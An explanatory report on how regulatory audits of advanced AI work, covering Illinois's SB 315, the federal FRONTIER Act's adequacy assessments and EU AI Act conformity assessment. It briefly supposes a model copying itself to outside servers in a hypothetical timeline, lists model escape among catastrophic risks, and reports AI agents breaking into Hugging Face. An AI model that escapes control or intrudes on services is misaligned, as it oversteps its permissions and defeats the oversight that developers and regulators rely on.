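# Regulatory audits of AI systems: what they require and who sets the requirements

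## What a regulatory audit is

In a regulatory audit, an outsider examines a company or its product against criteria stated in advance, and a public authority relies on the result. Financial statements, food supply chains and consumer products all get similar outside scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI gets less of it, since AI companies mostly test their own products and largely set the terms when they let outsiders in. Lawmakers have begun to change this. In July 2026, for example, Illinois passed a law that requires large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

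A *model* is the trained core of an AI product: a very large set of numbers, learned from data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A *system* is the model plus the rest of the working product, such as instructions, filters, a user interface and connections to other software. The *developer* builds the model or system. The *deployer* puts a system into use, and may be a hospital or a bank that has never trained a model. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Some lawmakers use it as a threshold because a developer can count it before the model is tested. *Frontier model* has no single definition. Brundage and colleagues use the term for general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. They chose capability over compute or spending because it is more directly related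 to risk.

### The parts of an audit

Auditors in other fields already have a vocabulary for their work. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and uses it to judge how far a set of criteria is met.

Suppose a developer has published a promise to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. In an audit of that promise, the developer is the company examined and the promise is the criterion. The evidence might be test logs, dated release records and interviews with the staff who ran the tests. In ISO's terms, evidence has to be relevant to the criterion and verifiable, so a manager's assurance that "we always do this" needs supporting evidence. The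 auditor compares the evidence with the criterion to arrive at findings, such as that one model was released two days too early, and then draws an overall conclusion. Auditors normally work from samples because they have limited time and money, and how sure they can be depends on what they examined.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) says audit criteria should be standardised and public, and should let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence. An auditor could form such an opinion on whether a company "tests every model before release", but not on whether it "takes safety seriously". Brundage and colleagues also worry about claims that an auditor can confirm but that tell people little, such as a company's claim only that it thought about safety before releasing a system.

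In ISO's general definition, whoever requests an audit is the "audit client". The client can be a regulator, a customer or the company itself, so an audit need not involve a public authority. An audit is regulatory when an authority uses the result to decide whether a product may go on sale, whether a company has broken the law, or whether to investigate further. Kalkar and colleagues state the principle that findings are "evidence, not verdicts", which leaves the decision to the authority.

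### What an audit is not

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance how many programming tasks out of a hundred it completes. That number becomes an audit finding only when someone has said which numbers are acceptable. The ISO/IEC vocabulary *Conformity assessment* (2020) makes a similar distinction between testing, which determines a characteristic, and auditing, which determines how far stated requirements are met. Evaluations can still supply much of an auditor's evidence.

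In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system to find out how it can go wrong. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a form of auditing. It fits that category only loosely, because a successful attack reveals a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this team did not break the safeguards in the time it had. An auditor can use either result, and can also check whether the developer did the red-teaming it promised.

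Impact assessments are broader than audits. They examine what a system might do to those it affects, often without a fixed standard to measure against. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) observes that the assessed organisation usually does the work itself. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, sought public comment on AI accountability, and its *Required Evaluations* (2024) records a suggestion that government require internal impact assessments instead of independent audits. Under such a rule, no one outside the organisation would have to examine the system.

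An official inspection sends public officers to look for themselves. In the regimes that Raji and colleagues surveyed, agencies were short of staff, so inspections tended to follow a complaint or a warning sign. A general audit requirement reaches every company in a class whether or not anyone has complained. (ISO/IEC use "inspection" more widely, for any examination that ends in a judgement of conformity.)

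A certificate is a statement that someone has demonstrated conformity. An audit may or may not lead to one. ISO/IEC reserve "certification" for statements by third parties, and say that the assurance does not by itself carry a legal guarantee. Accreditation is a statement about the certifying body's competence and impartiality.

### First, second and third parties

ISO sorts audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a company audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the company audits it, typically a customer checking a supplier. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation audits the company. ISO includes both certification bodies and government agencies in this last group.

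This classification works well enough for a manufacturer buying parts, but writers on AI can put the same auditor in any of the three categories. The table compares how ISO's vocabulary and five others classify two common cases. Two of the works in it are new to this report. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) deals with the access auditors need, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for a role for civil society in European AI audits.

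| Vocabulary | A firm that the developer hires and pays | A regulator's own staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | First party if it acts on the developer's behalf, third party if independent | Third party |
| ISO/IEC | First party if the developer controls it, third party if independent | Among the examples of second parties, as representing users |
| Raji and colleagues | Disputed: some say third party, but perhaps not "external" | Third party |
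| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | "External", as distinct from third party | Third party |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Second party | Third party, having no contract with the developer |
| *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* | Independent, given rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest | Independent, having no contract with the developer |

The term "third-party audit" is used inconsistently, so it conveys little on its own in a bill or a press release. Raji and colleagues therefore look at the actual arrangements, such as who selects the auditor and who pays. A regulatory audit requires at least that the auditor and the company be different, and ISO/IEC's remark about control seems the right test of that. A consultant who works under the developer's direction is doing a first-party audit, even if the report carries another firm's name.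 A firm that the developer pays but does not direct can qualify, though whether it stays independent in practice is a separate question.

### Processes, model, system in use

An auditor of AI can examine how the organisation works, what the model does, and what happens when a system built on the model is in use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) notes an older division between "process audits" and "technology-oriented audits". The model and the system both fall on the technology side, but they still need to be distinguished.

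An audit can examine a developer's processes, its model or the system that uses the model, and one can pass while another fails. For example, a supermarket chain might rank job applications with software that uses a developer's language model. An auditor finds that the developer's staff ran every test in the company's plan, kept the records and got the right signatures, so the processes pass. But the model fails because it marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, which the plan didn't test for. The developer fixes this, and the next version passes because it treats equally good applications equally. However, the chain's software cuts off each CV after the first page, and people with long careers lose experience that would have got them an interview. The system in use fails even though nothing is wrong with the model. The chain repairs its software, and the system passes after a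 year of hiring records looks fair. By then, the developer has stopped testing new versions before releasing them, so its processes fail and there is little reason to trust the next update.

One reason to audit processes is technical. Manheim and colleagues point out that an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that leave no visible trace in the finished model, so an auditor who sees only the model will miss the tampering. They compare AI to drugs and nuclear power, where inspecting the end product is not enough to establish that it is safe.

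Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, argue for auditing the whole AI system. Their starting example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated and deployed the control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in countering the errors it could cause. Aviation auditors follow the rule that system-level faults need system-level tests. By contrast, Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI were aimed at the model and 3 per cent at the full system. Their own search found 58 documents on AI audits that treat the integration of components as central, and about two thirds of those propose or conceptualise a method without applying an existing one.

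Researchers disagree about where to assign scarce auditors. Brundage and colleagues want them to audit frontier developers as whole organisations. They argue that one improvement there reaches every product built on the model, that a model can do harm without being released, and that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. Kalkar and colleagues think this focus lets developers' concerns set the agenda. In their view, the need for an audit depends on how a model is used. If the same model screens job applicants and drafts emails, perhaps only the screening warrants an audit. They would also limit each finding to the version and setting that the auditor examined. The two positions overlap, since Brundage and colleagues also want separate checks on deployment in high-risk settings. In the supermarket example, no single audit would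 have caught all three failures.

### Five decisions behind an audit requirement

Whoever sets up an audit requirement has to settle five things, and different bodies can settle each of them.

1. *That there be an audit.* A legislature can require one, a regulator can order one if it has the power, and a developer can volunteer.
2. *Against what.* The legislature can write the criterion into the statute, leave it to a regulator or a standards body, or hold the developer to a plan that the developer wrote.
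3. *By whom.* The legislature can set qualifications and a regulator can license or assign auditors; failing that, the developer picks.
4. *With what access.* A legislature can give auditors a right to see documents and models, a regulator can rule on disputes, and an auditor can decline to reach a conclusion without the evidence, but in the absence of any rule the developer decides by contract.
5. *With what consequence.* The legislature fixes the penalties and a regulator or court applies them, while the auditor reports and the developer makes corrections.

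Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in fields from finance to health care and reached a similar list: scope, independence, privileges, professional standards and what happens after the audit.

Whether to require audits at all is contested. NTIA argues that independent evaluations should be required where warranted, because they check false claims and give companies a reason to build better evaluation systems. Opponents replied that accepted standards did not exist yet and that the cost would fall hardest on small firms. A US Chamber of Commerce body put the price of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a group working on certification answered that this was modest compared with the cost of developing a system. The cost objection looks weak for frontier developers. The objection about standards is harder to dismiss, because an audit without settled criteria mostly reflects the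 auditor's opinion.

Manheim and colleagues distinguish AI standards, which set out what a system or its vendor must do, from audit standards, which set out how an auditor must check. A country can have many standards of one kind and very few of the other.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that those who write the rules should not apply them, those who pay for an audit should not control it, and auditors should have no say in which risks deserve regulation. Existing arrangements often separate these roles less strictly. A statute may require only that an audit take place. If the developer then writes the criterion, chooses the auditor and limits the auditor's access, it has made three of the five decisions.

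### Two hard cases

A developer might hire an outside group to test a new model for dangerous capabilities, give it two weeks, and publish some of the results in its release report. This is not a regulatory audit, even if the testing is excellent. The tester is an outsider as long as the developer does not direct the work, but no authority is involved, and the tester may only take measurements without judging them against a criterion.

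A regulatory audit's report can be published only in part, but the developer must not control what the authority sees. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports if the full version goes to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Raji and colleagues mention HireVue, a seller of hiring software, which hired a consultancy to audit its product and controlled publication; conflicting accounts of the audit followed. The case is less clear when an agency reads a developer's published summary and, reassured, takes no action. The agency has loosely relied on the result, but it seems better to require that a law or an official order gave the report its role beforehand, because otherwise a well-written press release could count as a regulatory audit.

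In the other case, a regulator examines a developer with its own staff and no private auditor. ISO classifies this as a third-party audit, and Raji and colleagues give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration auditing a medical AI tool before it reaches the market. The examination meets the definition of an audit as long as the staff work against criteria stated in advance and reach a documented conclusion. An officer who responds to a complaint by looking at whatever seems suspicious is conducting an inspection, though the two will sometimes be hard to tell apart. Because the auditor and the authority are the same body, there is no concern that the auditor is trying to please a client.

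Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors, arguing that they can pay higher salaries and expand faster, and that spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. The record of public examiners in AI partly supports the point about expertise. Raji and colleagues report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After outside researchers raised the problem, the institute measured those differences and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

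## Auditing compliance with a safety plan, and auditing the plan itself

In a *compliance audit*, an auditor checks whether a developer followed the law or its own published safety plan. In an *adequacy assessment*, the auditor judges whether the plan would reduce the risk enough if the developer followed it. For the most advanced AI, the plan is usually a *frontier AI framework*, a document in which the developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Illinois will require compliance audits from 2028. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require them nationally and add adequacy assessments for the biggest developers.

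### A weak plan kept and a strong plan broken

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have different safety frameworks. Alder's contains one test for biological weapons. Staff ask each new model fifty multiple-choice questions, and Alder releases the model unless it answers all fifty correctly. Alder has run the test every time and kept excellent records. Birch's framework requires more: biologists spend two weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of each new version, another team attacks the safeguards, and a manager with no sales targets approves the release. Birch did all this for eleven versions, but for the twelfth, a small update, it cut the biologists' testing to three days to meet a launch date.

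A compliance auditor would give Alder a clean report and record a deviation at Birch. An adequacy assessor would probably rank Birch higher, because a quiz shows little about whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work, and a model that misses one question in fifty can still be dangerous.

Birch's lapse would still matter to the adequacy assessor, because she can't rely on even a strong plan if the company doesn't follow it. If Birch can shorten testing once to meet a launch date, its plan is weaker in practice than on paper. She would want to know who approved the change and whether anyone objected.

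A developer that faces only compliance audits has a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments, because vague commitments are harder for an auditor to find broken. Publishing the framework counters this incentive to some extent, since outsiders can criticize a weak one. But they can't see the test results or internal arguments that would show how weak it is.

### What Illinois will audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the votes as 110 to 0 in the state House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

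Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The audit duty falls only on a "large frontier developer", which has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

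From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework, review it yearly, and publish a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model. Section 10 also requires it to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, and forbids it to mislead anyone about its safety practices. The required audit does not cover the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

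The General Assembly came closest to requiring an adequate plan when it listed ten topics a framework must describe, including the developer's risk thresholds, its safeguards, its cybersecurity, and its use of third parties to assess whether the safeguards work. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The Act sets no minimum strength for safeguards and no maximum for risk thresholds. Alder could pass the audit by adding a paragraph on each missing topic and then following what it wrote. An auditor might refuse to count a single empty sentence as a description, but that would rule out few frameworks beyond the least detailed ones.

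The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. To let readers judge the audit itself, the report must also state who took part, any conflicts of interest they had, their method, and the kind of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The assessment of internal controls is perhaps the most useful part in a case like Birch's, where the auditor needs to know how a testing rule could be set aside to meet a launch date.

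Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. If those officials request access to the report under the Act, they again get the redacted version. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, but it must describe and justify each redaction. This is a weakness because the audited company edits the copy that officials read, at least until an investigation or a lawsuit produces the original. Legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes hold the full text, because they exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests.

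A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. Under the Act, the duties to have a framework and to have it audited begin on the same day, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The first published report may therefore arrive well after January 2028.

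California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit provisions. Cooley (2026) describes the two earlier laws as relying on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance. An official in California or New York who doubts a developer's account has no yearly outside report to consult and would have to investigate from scratch.

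### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The sponsors' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as Illinois and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but it sorts developers by spending as well as revenue.

| | Illinois, "large" | Federal bill, "large" | Federal bill, "very large" |
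|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $500 million in a calendar year | Over $50 million in 36 months | Over $5 billion in 36 months |
| Spending on AI development | No threshold | At least $1 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months |
| Examination | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit and continuing adequacy assessment |
| Criterion | Section 10 of the Act, which includes following the framework | The developer's framework | The framework, and whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |

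The two "large" categories overlap only partly. A start-up that has spent $2 billion and earned $60 million over three years would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that trained one frontier model cheaply would need only the Illinois audit.

The compliance audit in the federal bill closely follows the Illinois wording, but the bill improves on Illinois by also requiring frameworks to meet minimum standards. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue those standards and would review them every year. If they were demanding, Alder could not lawfully publish its fifty-question plan, and a clean compliance report would be more informative.

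Only very large developers would need an adequacy assessment. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), an auditor with a federal licence, to assess continuously whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The assessment would cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases. The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the official copy first.

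### Alder's year under the bill

Suppose a later Congress enacts the same text, and Alder has grown to $9 billion in revenue and $14 billion in AI spending over three years. Alder retains an IVO on 1 September 2028. In January 2029 its compliance auditor reports that Alder has fully followed its framework.

The IVO delivers its first report on 1 March. It finds the biology quiz inadequate and recommends hands-on trials by biologists. It also finds that Alder's employees use new models for months before anyone tests them, and recommends testing before internal use. Alder agrees to the trials but declines to test before internal use, and offers to keep better logs instead.

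| Date in 2029 | Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends its report to Alder and the Under Secretary | At least one report every 6 months |
| 15 March | Alder tells the IVO what it has done or will do | 14 days after Alder receives the report |
| 22 March | The IVO gives its opinion: the trials are adequate, the logs are not | 7 days after the IVO receives Alder's answer |
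| 31 March | Alder sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report | 30 days after Alder receives the report |
| 10 May | The IVO determines that a new version's hacking skill has made its March recommendations insufficient | |
| 17 May | The IVO sends a supplemental report | 7 days after that determination |
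| 24 May | Alder answers | 7 days after Alder receives the supplemental report |
| 31 May | The IVO gives an opinion on the answer | 7 days after the IVO receives it |
| 7 June | Alder sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary | 21 days after Alder receives the supplemental report |
| 20 June | The IVO finds the model copying itself to outside servers and judges a catastrophe imminent | |
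| 23 June | The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce | As soon as practicable, and within 72 hours |
| 1 September | The IVO's next regular report is due | 6 months after the last one |

These dates are the latest the bill allows. The IVO would also have to send a supplemental report if it found that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, or that something Alder told the Under Secretary in a post-assessment report had become inaccurate or misleading. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether Alder was running its new trials.

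After the referral, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order issued on 25 June would lapse by 9 August unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost Alder up to $10 million a day.

Enforcement is weak between 31 March and 20 June, when the IVO has called Alder's logging inadequate and the Under Secretary has read the opinion, but Alder carries on. The bill has penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, withholding access or missing a report, but none for disagreeing with a recommendation. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Unless those rules were strict, a developer whose risk was unacceptable but not imminent would face little besides publicity.

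### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO assesses whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. This criterion is at least explicit, and it doesn't require a model to carry no risk, which would be impossible.

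Read literally, though, it can permit a great deal of risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $300 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. If an assessor values each life at $10 million, the accident would cost $100 billion, so its expected cost is $1 billion. The benefits are 300 times that, and the model passes. An assessor who simply multiplies probabilities by sizes would pass the model even if the chance of the accident were one in two, which I doubt any of the sponsors intend.

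Very large disasters have the opposite effect. If the assessor gives the same model one chance in 10,000 of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is $8 trillion and the model fails badly. At one chance in ten million, the expected loss is $8 billion and it passes easily. The threshold between passing and failing is about one in 270,000, and no existing test can distinguish between these probabilities. An assessor could exclude such remote dangers because the bill counts only "foreseeable and material" risks, but deciding to exclude them is also a judgement.

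The criterion also compares total benefits with total risk. Once the benefits outweigh the risk, the IVO has no clear ground to insist on a further safeguard, even one that costs $10 million and halves the risk, because the bill tells the IVO to recommend the actions necessary to reach the acceptable level. Much of the evidence about benefits would also come from the developer, which knows its product best and has a strong incentive to be optimistic. The bill doesn't specify whether to subtract benefits that a rival's safer model would provide anyway, or how to treat people who bear the risk without sharing in the benefits. The Under Secretary could settle some of this in the minimum requirements for assessments.

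### Should the law require adequacy assessments?

The case for requiring them runs roughly as follows.

1. Some frontier models could contribute to disasters that no penalty or compensation would put right.
2. Developers write their own frameworks and gain from early release, so some frameworks will be too lenient.
3. A compliance audit takes the framework as given and can't show that it is too lenient.
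4. Outside assessors with good access can recognise a lenient framework often enough to justify the cost.
5. Without a legal duty, the developers that most need such an assessment are the likeliest to avoid one.
6. The law should therefore require adequacy assessments, at least of the developers whose models pose the greatest risk.

The claim about incentives is hard to dispute. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares AI developers with Boeing, which doesn't decide alone whether its aircraft are ready to fly, and with drug companies, which don't make the final judgment on their own trials. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes the main point in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), where he writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. The comparison is weaker as evidence that assessment would work, because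 examiners of aircraft and drugs have long records of failures to learn from.

An opponent who accepts that compliance audits miss lenient frameworks could still prefer that a regulator write detailed minimum requirements and have compliance auditors enforce them. That would deal with Alder's quiz, but it would work less well for a danger that appears in one developer's newest model a month after the regulator's yearly review. The bill's supplemental reports seem designed for that situation.

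Most of the disagreement is about whether outsiders can judge a framework at all. There is no agreed measure of acceptable catastrophic risk, and the arithmetic above shows how far two honest assessors could differ. The lack of a measure is a strong objection to a finding that a developer's risk is acceptable, but a much weaker one to a finding of a specific fault. Assessors don't need an agreed measure to see that a fifty-question quiz doesn't test laboratory skills, or that a safeguard fails whenever a user rephrases the request.

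The other objection is that auditors would be setting policy. How much danger the public should bear in exchange for useful software is a political question, and an IVO is a private organisation that the developer hires. Kalkar and colleagues' principle that auditors should have no say in which risks deserve regulation supports this objection. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, answers that the bill sets one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets licensed verifiers compete only over methods. The bill is worded that way, but in practice the methods include how much weight to give a death and which remote dangers to ignore, and those choices decide the result. The Under Secretary would approve each IVO's methods before licensing it, so an official would at least have accepted the choices.

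Congress could answer much of this objection by amending the bill so that the Under Secretary, rather than the IVO, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The IVO would still report the faults it found, its estimate of the remaining risk and how unsure it was. The developer would get the same scrutiny, and an official who answers to elected politicians would make the political choice.

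### Support, opposition and state law

The bill has six sponsors, three from each party. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte argues that the bill focuses on the largest developers and gives them clear rules, and a summary from the lawmakers presents uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. Supporters quoted in Capitol Releases say that outside evaluation would build expertise beyond the executive branch and show how laboratories use their models internally.

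OpenAI supports the bill in part. In his statement of 9 September 2026, Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessment, but did not name the FRONTIER Act. Six days later, at a roundtable with lawmakers, he backed the Act's proposal for third-party assessments. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports "parts of" the bill and that this is the first time it has backed a federal mandate of this kind. OpenAI had already supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

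Most of the recorded opposition is to the Great American AI Act, the earlier and broader draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of. Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft on 4 June. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates revolted against it and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Not all these critics can be counted as opponents of H.R. 9925, which is a different text, but the dispute over state law applies to it too.

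The new bill would override state law on fewer subjects but for longer, since the override has no end date. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that deploy AI, their protections for minors and their own purchasing rules. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties under the federal Act. Because of the word "new", it is debatable whether the override covers laws already on the books, but its likely targets include the audit duty in SB 315. Without that duty, the company with $600 million in yearly revenue and modest AI spending would not be required to have any audit.

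A provision of Illinois's SB 315 weakens the patchwork argument against it. The state can designate a federal law with substantially equivalent audit and reporting requirements, and a developer that follows the federal law then counts as complying with the state one. Developers could thus avoid duplicate audits without a federal override of state law. This works only if Illinois officials accept the federal audit as equivalent, and other states may not offer the same option. OpenAI's Lehane prefers federal assessment but wants states to keep legislating until Congress acts, and says that harmonising rules should not stop them from changing.

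The FRONTIER Act will lapse if both chambers have not passed it when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and to add language on containing models after the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

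## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act start from the developer and its safety plan, whereas the European Union mostly starts from the product. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats high-risk AI systems much as older EU laws treat lifts and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must show that it meets legal requirements, through a procedure called *conformity assessment*. The developer then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark familiar from toys and phone chargers, and may sell the system throughout the EU. For most kinds of high-risk system, the developer does the whole assessment itself, without approval from an outside auditor.

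### Which systems are high-risk

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most AI systems unregulated. High-risk systems fall between these two groups. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as CV-sorting software, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. These are *stand-alone* systems, which are high-risk because of how people use them. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

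An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a surgical robot, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. In July 2026 the EU narrowed this category by amending the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. AI requirements for machinery will come under the EU's machinery regulation instead.

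A developer may itself conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption. The developer must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system, and show the reasons to any authority that asks.

All high-risk systems have to meet the same broad requirements. The developer must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, write instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

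### The two routes in Article 43

Under *internal control* (Annex VI), the developer checks its own procedures and product. Under Annex VII, a *notified body* checks them instead. This is an organisation, usually private, that an EU country has designated to do so. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who takes which route, and the 2026 amendments changed the part about products.

| System | Route |
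|---|---|
| Biometric, and the developer has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The developer chooses internal control or a notified body |
| Biometric, in any other case | Notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III | Internal control |
| AI in a product under Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added |
| AI that is both in such a product and in Annex III | The product law's own procedure |

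Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and anyone who follows them is presumed to have met the law. If the standards aren't produced, the Commission can write common specifications as a substitute.

AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. But some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. The amended Article 43, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps that option for products that contain high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

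The Commission can extend the notified-body route to the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work.

### A CV-screening tool

Cedar, a hypothetical company, sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Annex III covers employment, and because the software profiles people, Cedar can't use the exemption for systems without significant risk. Cedar has to follow Annex VI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

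Cedar's staff first verify that its quality management system, which is its written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and correcting faults, complies with Article 17 of the Act. They then examine the technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the high-risk requirements. They also verify that Cedar's development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. Cedar signs the declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database.

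Suppose tests show that the software rejects 23 per cent of qualified women and 20 per cent of equally qualified men. The Act requires Cedar to look for bias and reduce it, but doesn't set a limit on how much may remain. Cedar's staff have to decide whether a gap of three percentage points is acceptable, and they have an interest in releasing the product. Nobody outside the company needs to read the file before employers start using the software. This is a first-party audit, so it isn't a regulatory audit in the sense used here, even though the law requires it.

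The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, justify this choice as suitable for an initial phase because professional certifiers had limited experience with such systems. That was a fair reason when the EU passed the Act in 2024. It will weaken as certifiers gain experience with biometrics and medical AI, which is presumably why the Commission can extend outside assessment to more systems.

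### A remote biometric identification system

A second hypothetical company, Larch, sells a system that compares faces in camera footage with photographs of people banned from a stadium, which we assume data-protection law allows. Larch may use internal control only if it has applied standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. If a standard is missing, or Larch has followed only part of it, Larch needs a notified body. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, Larch needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

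This is a strange way to decide who gets an outside audit. The system is equally dangerous to a misidentified football supporter whichever route Larch takes, and Larch makes the initial claim that it followed the standards in full. The rule makes more sense if the standards are precise enough to leave an assessor little to judge, but most are still in development. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management. If the high-risk rules applied today, Larch would therefore need a notified body.

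Larch can choose any notified body designated for systems like its own. Under Annex VII, the body then works through these steps.

1. It assesses Larch's quality management system, and gives reasons for its decision.
2. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant to its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary by remote connection.
3. It can demand more evidence or more tests. If Larch's tests don't satisfy it, it must run suitable tests itself.
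4. It can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only with a reasoned request and after other reasonable ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient.
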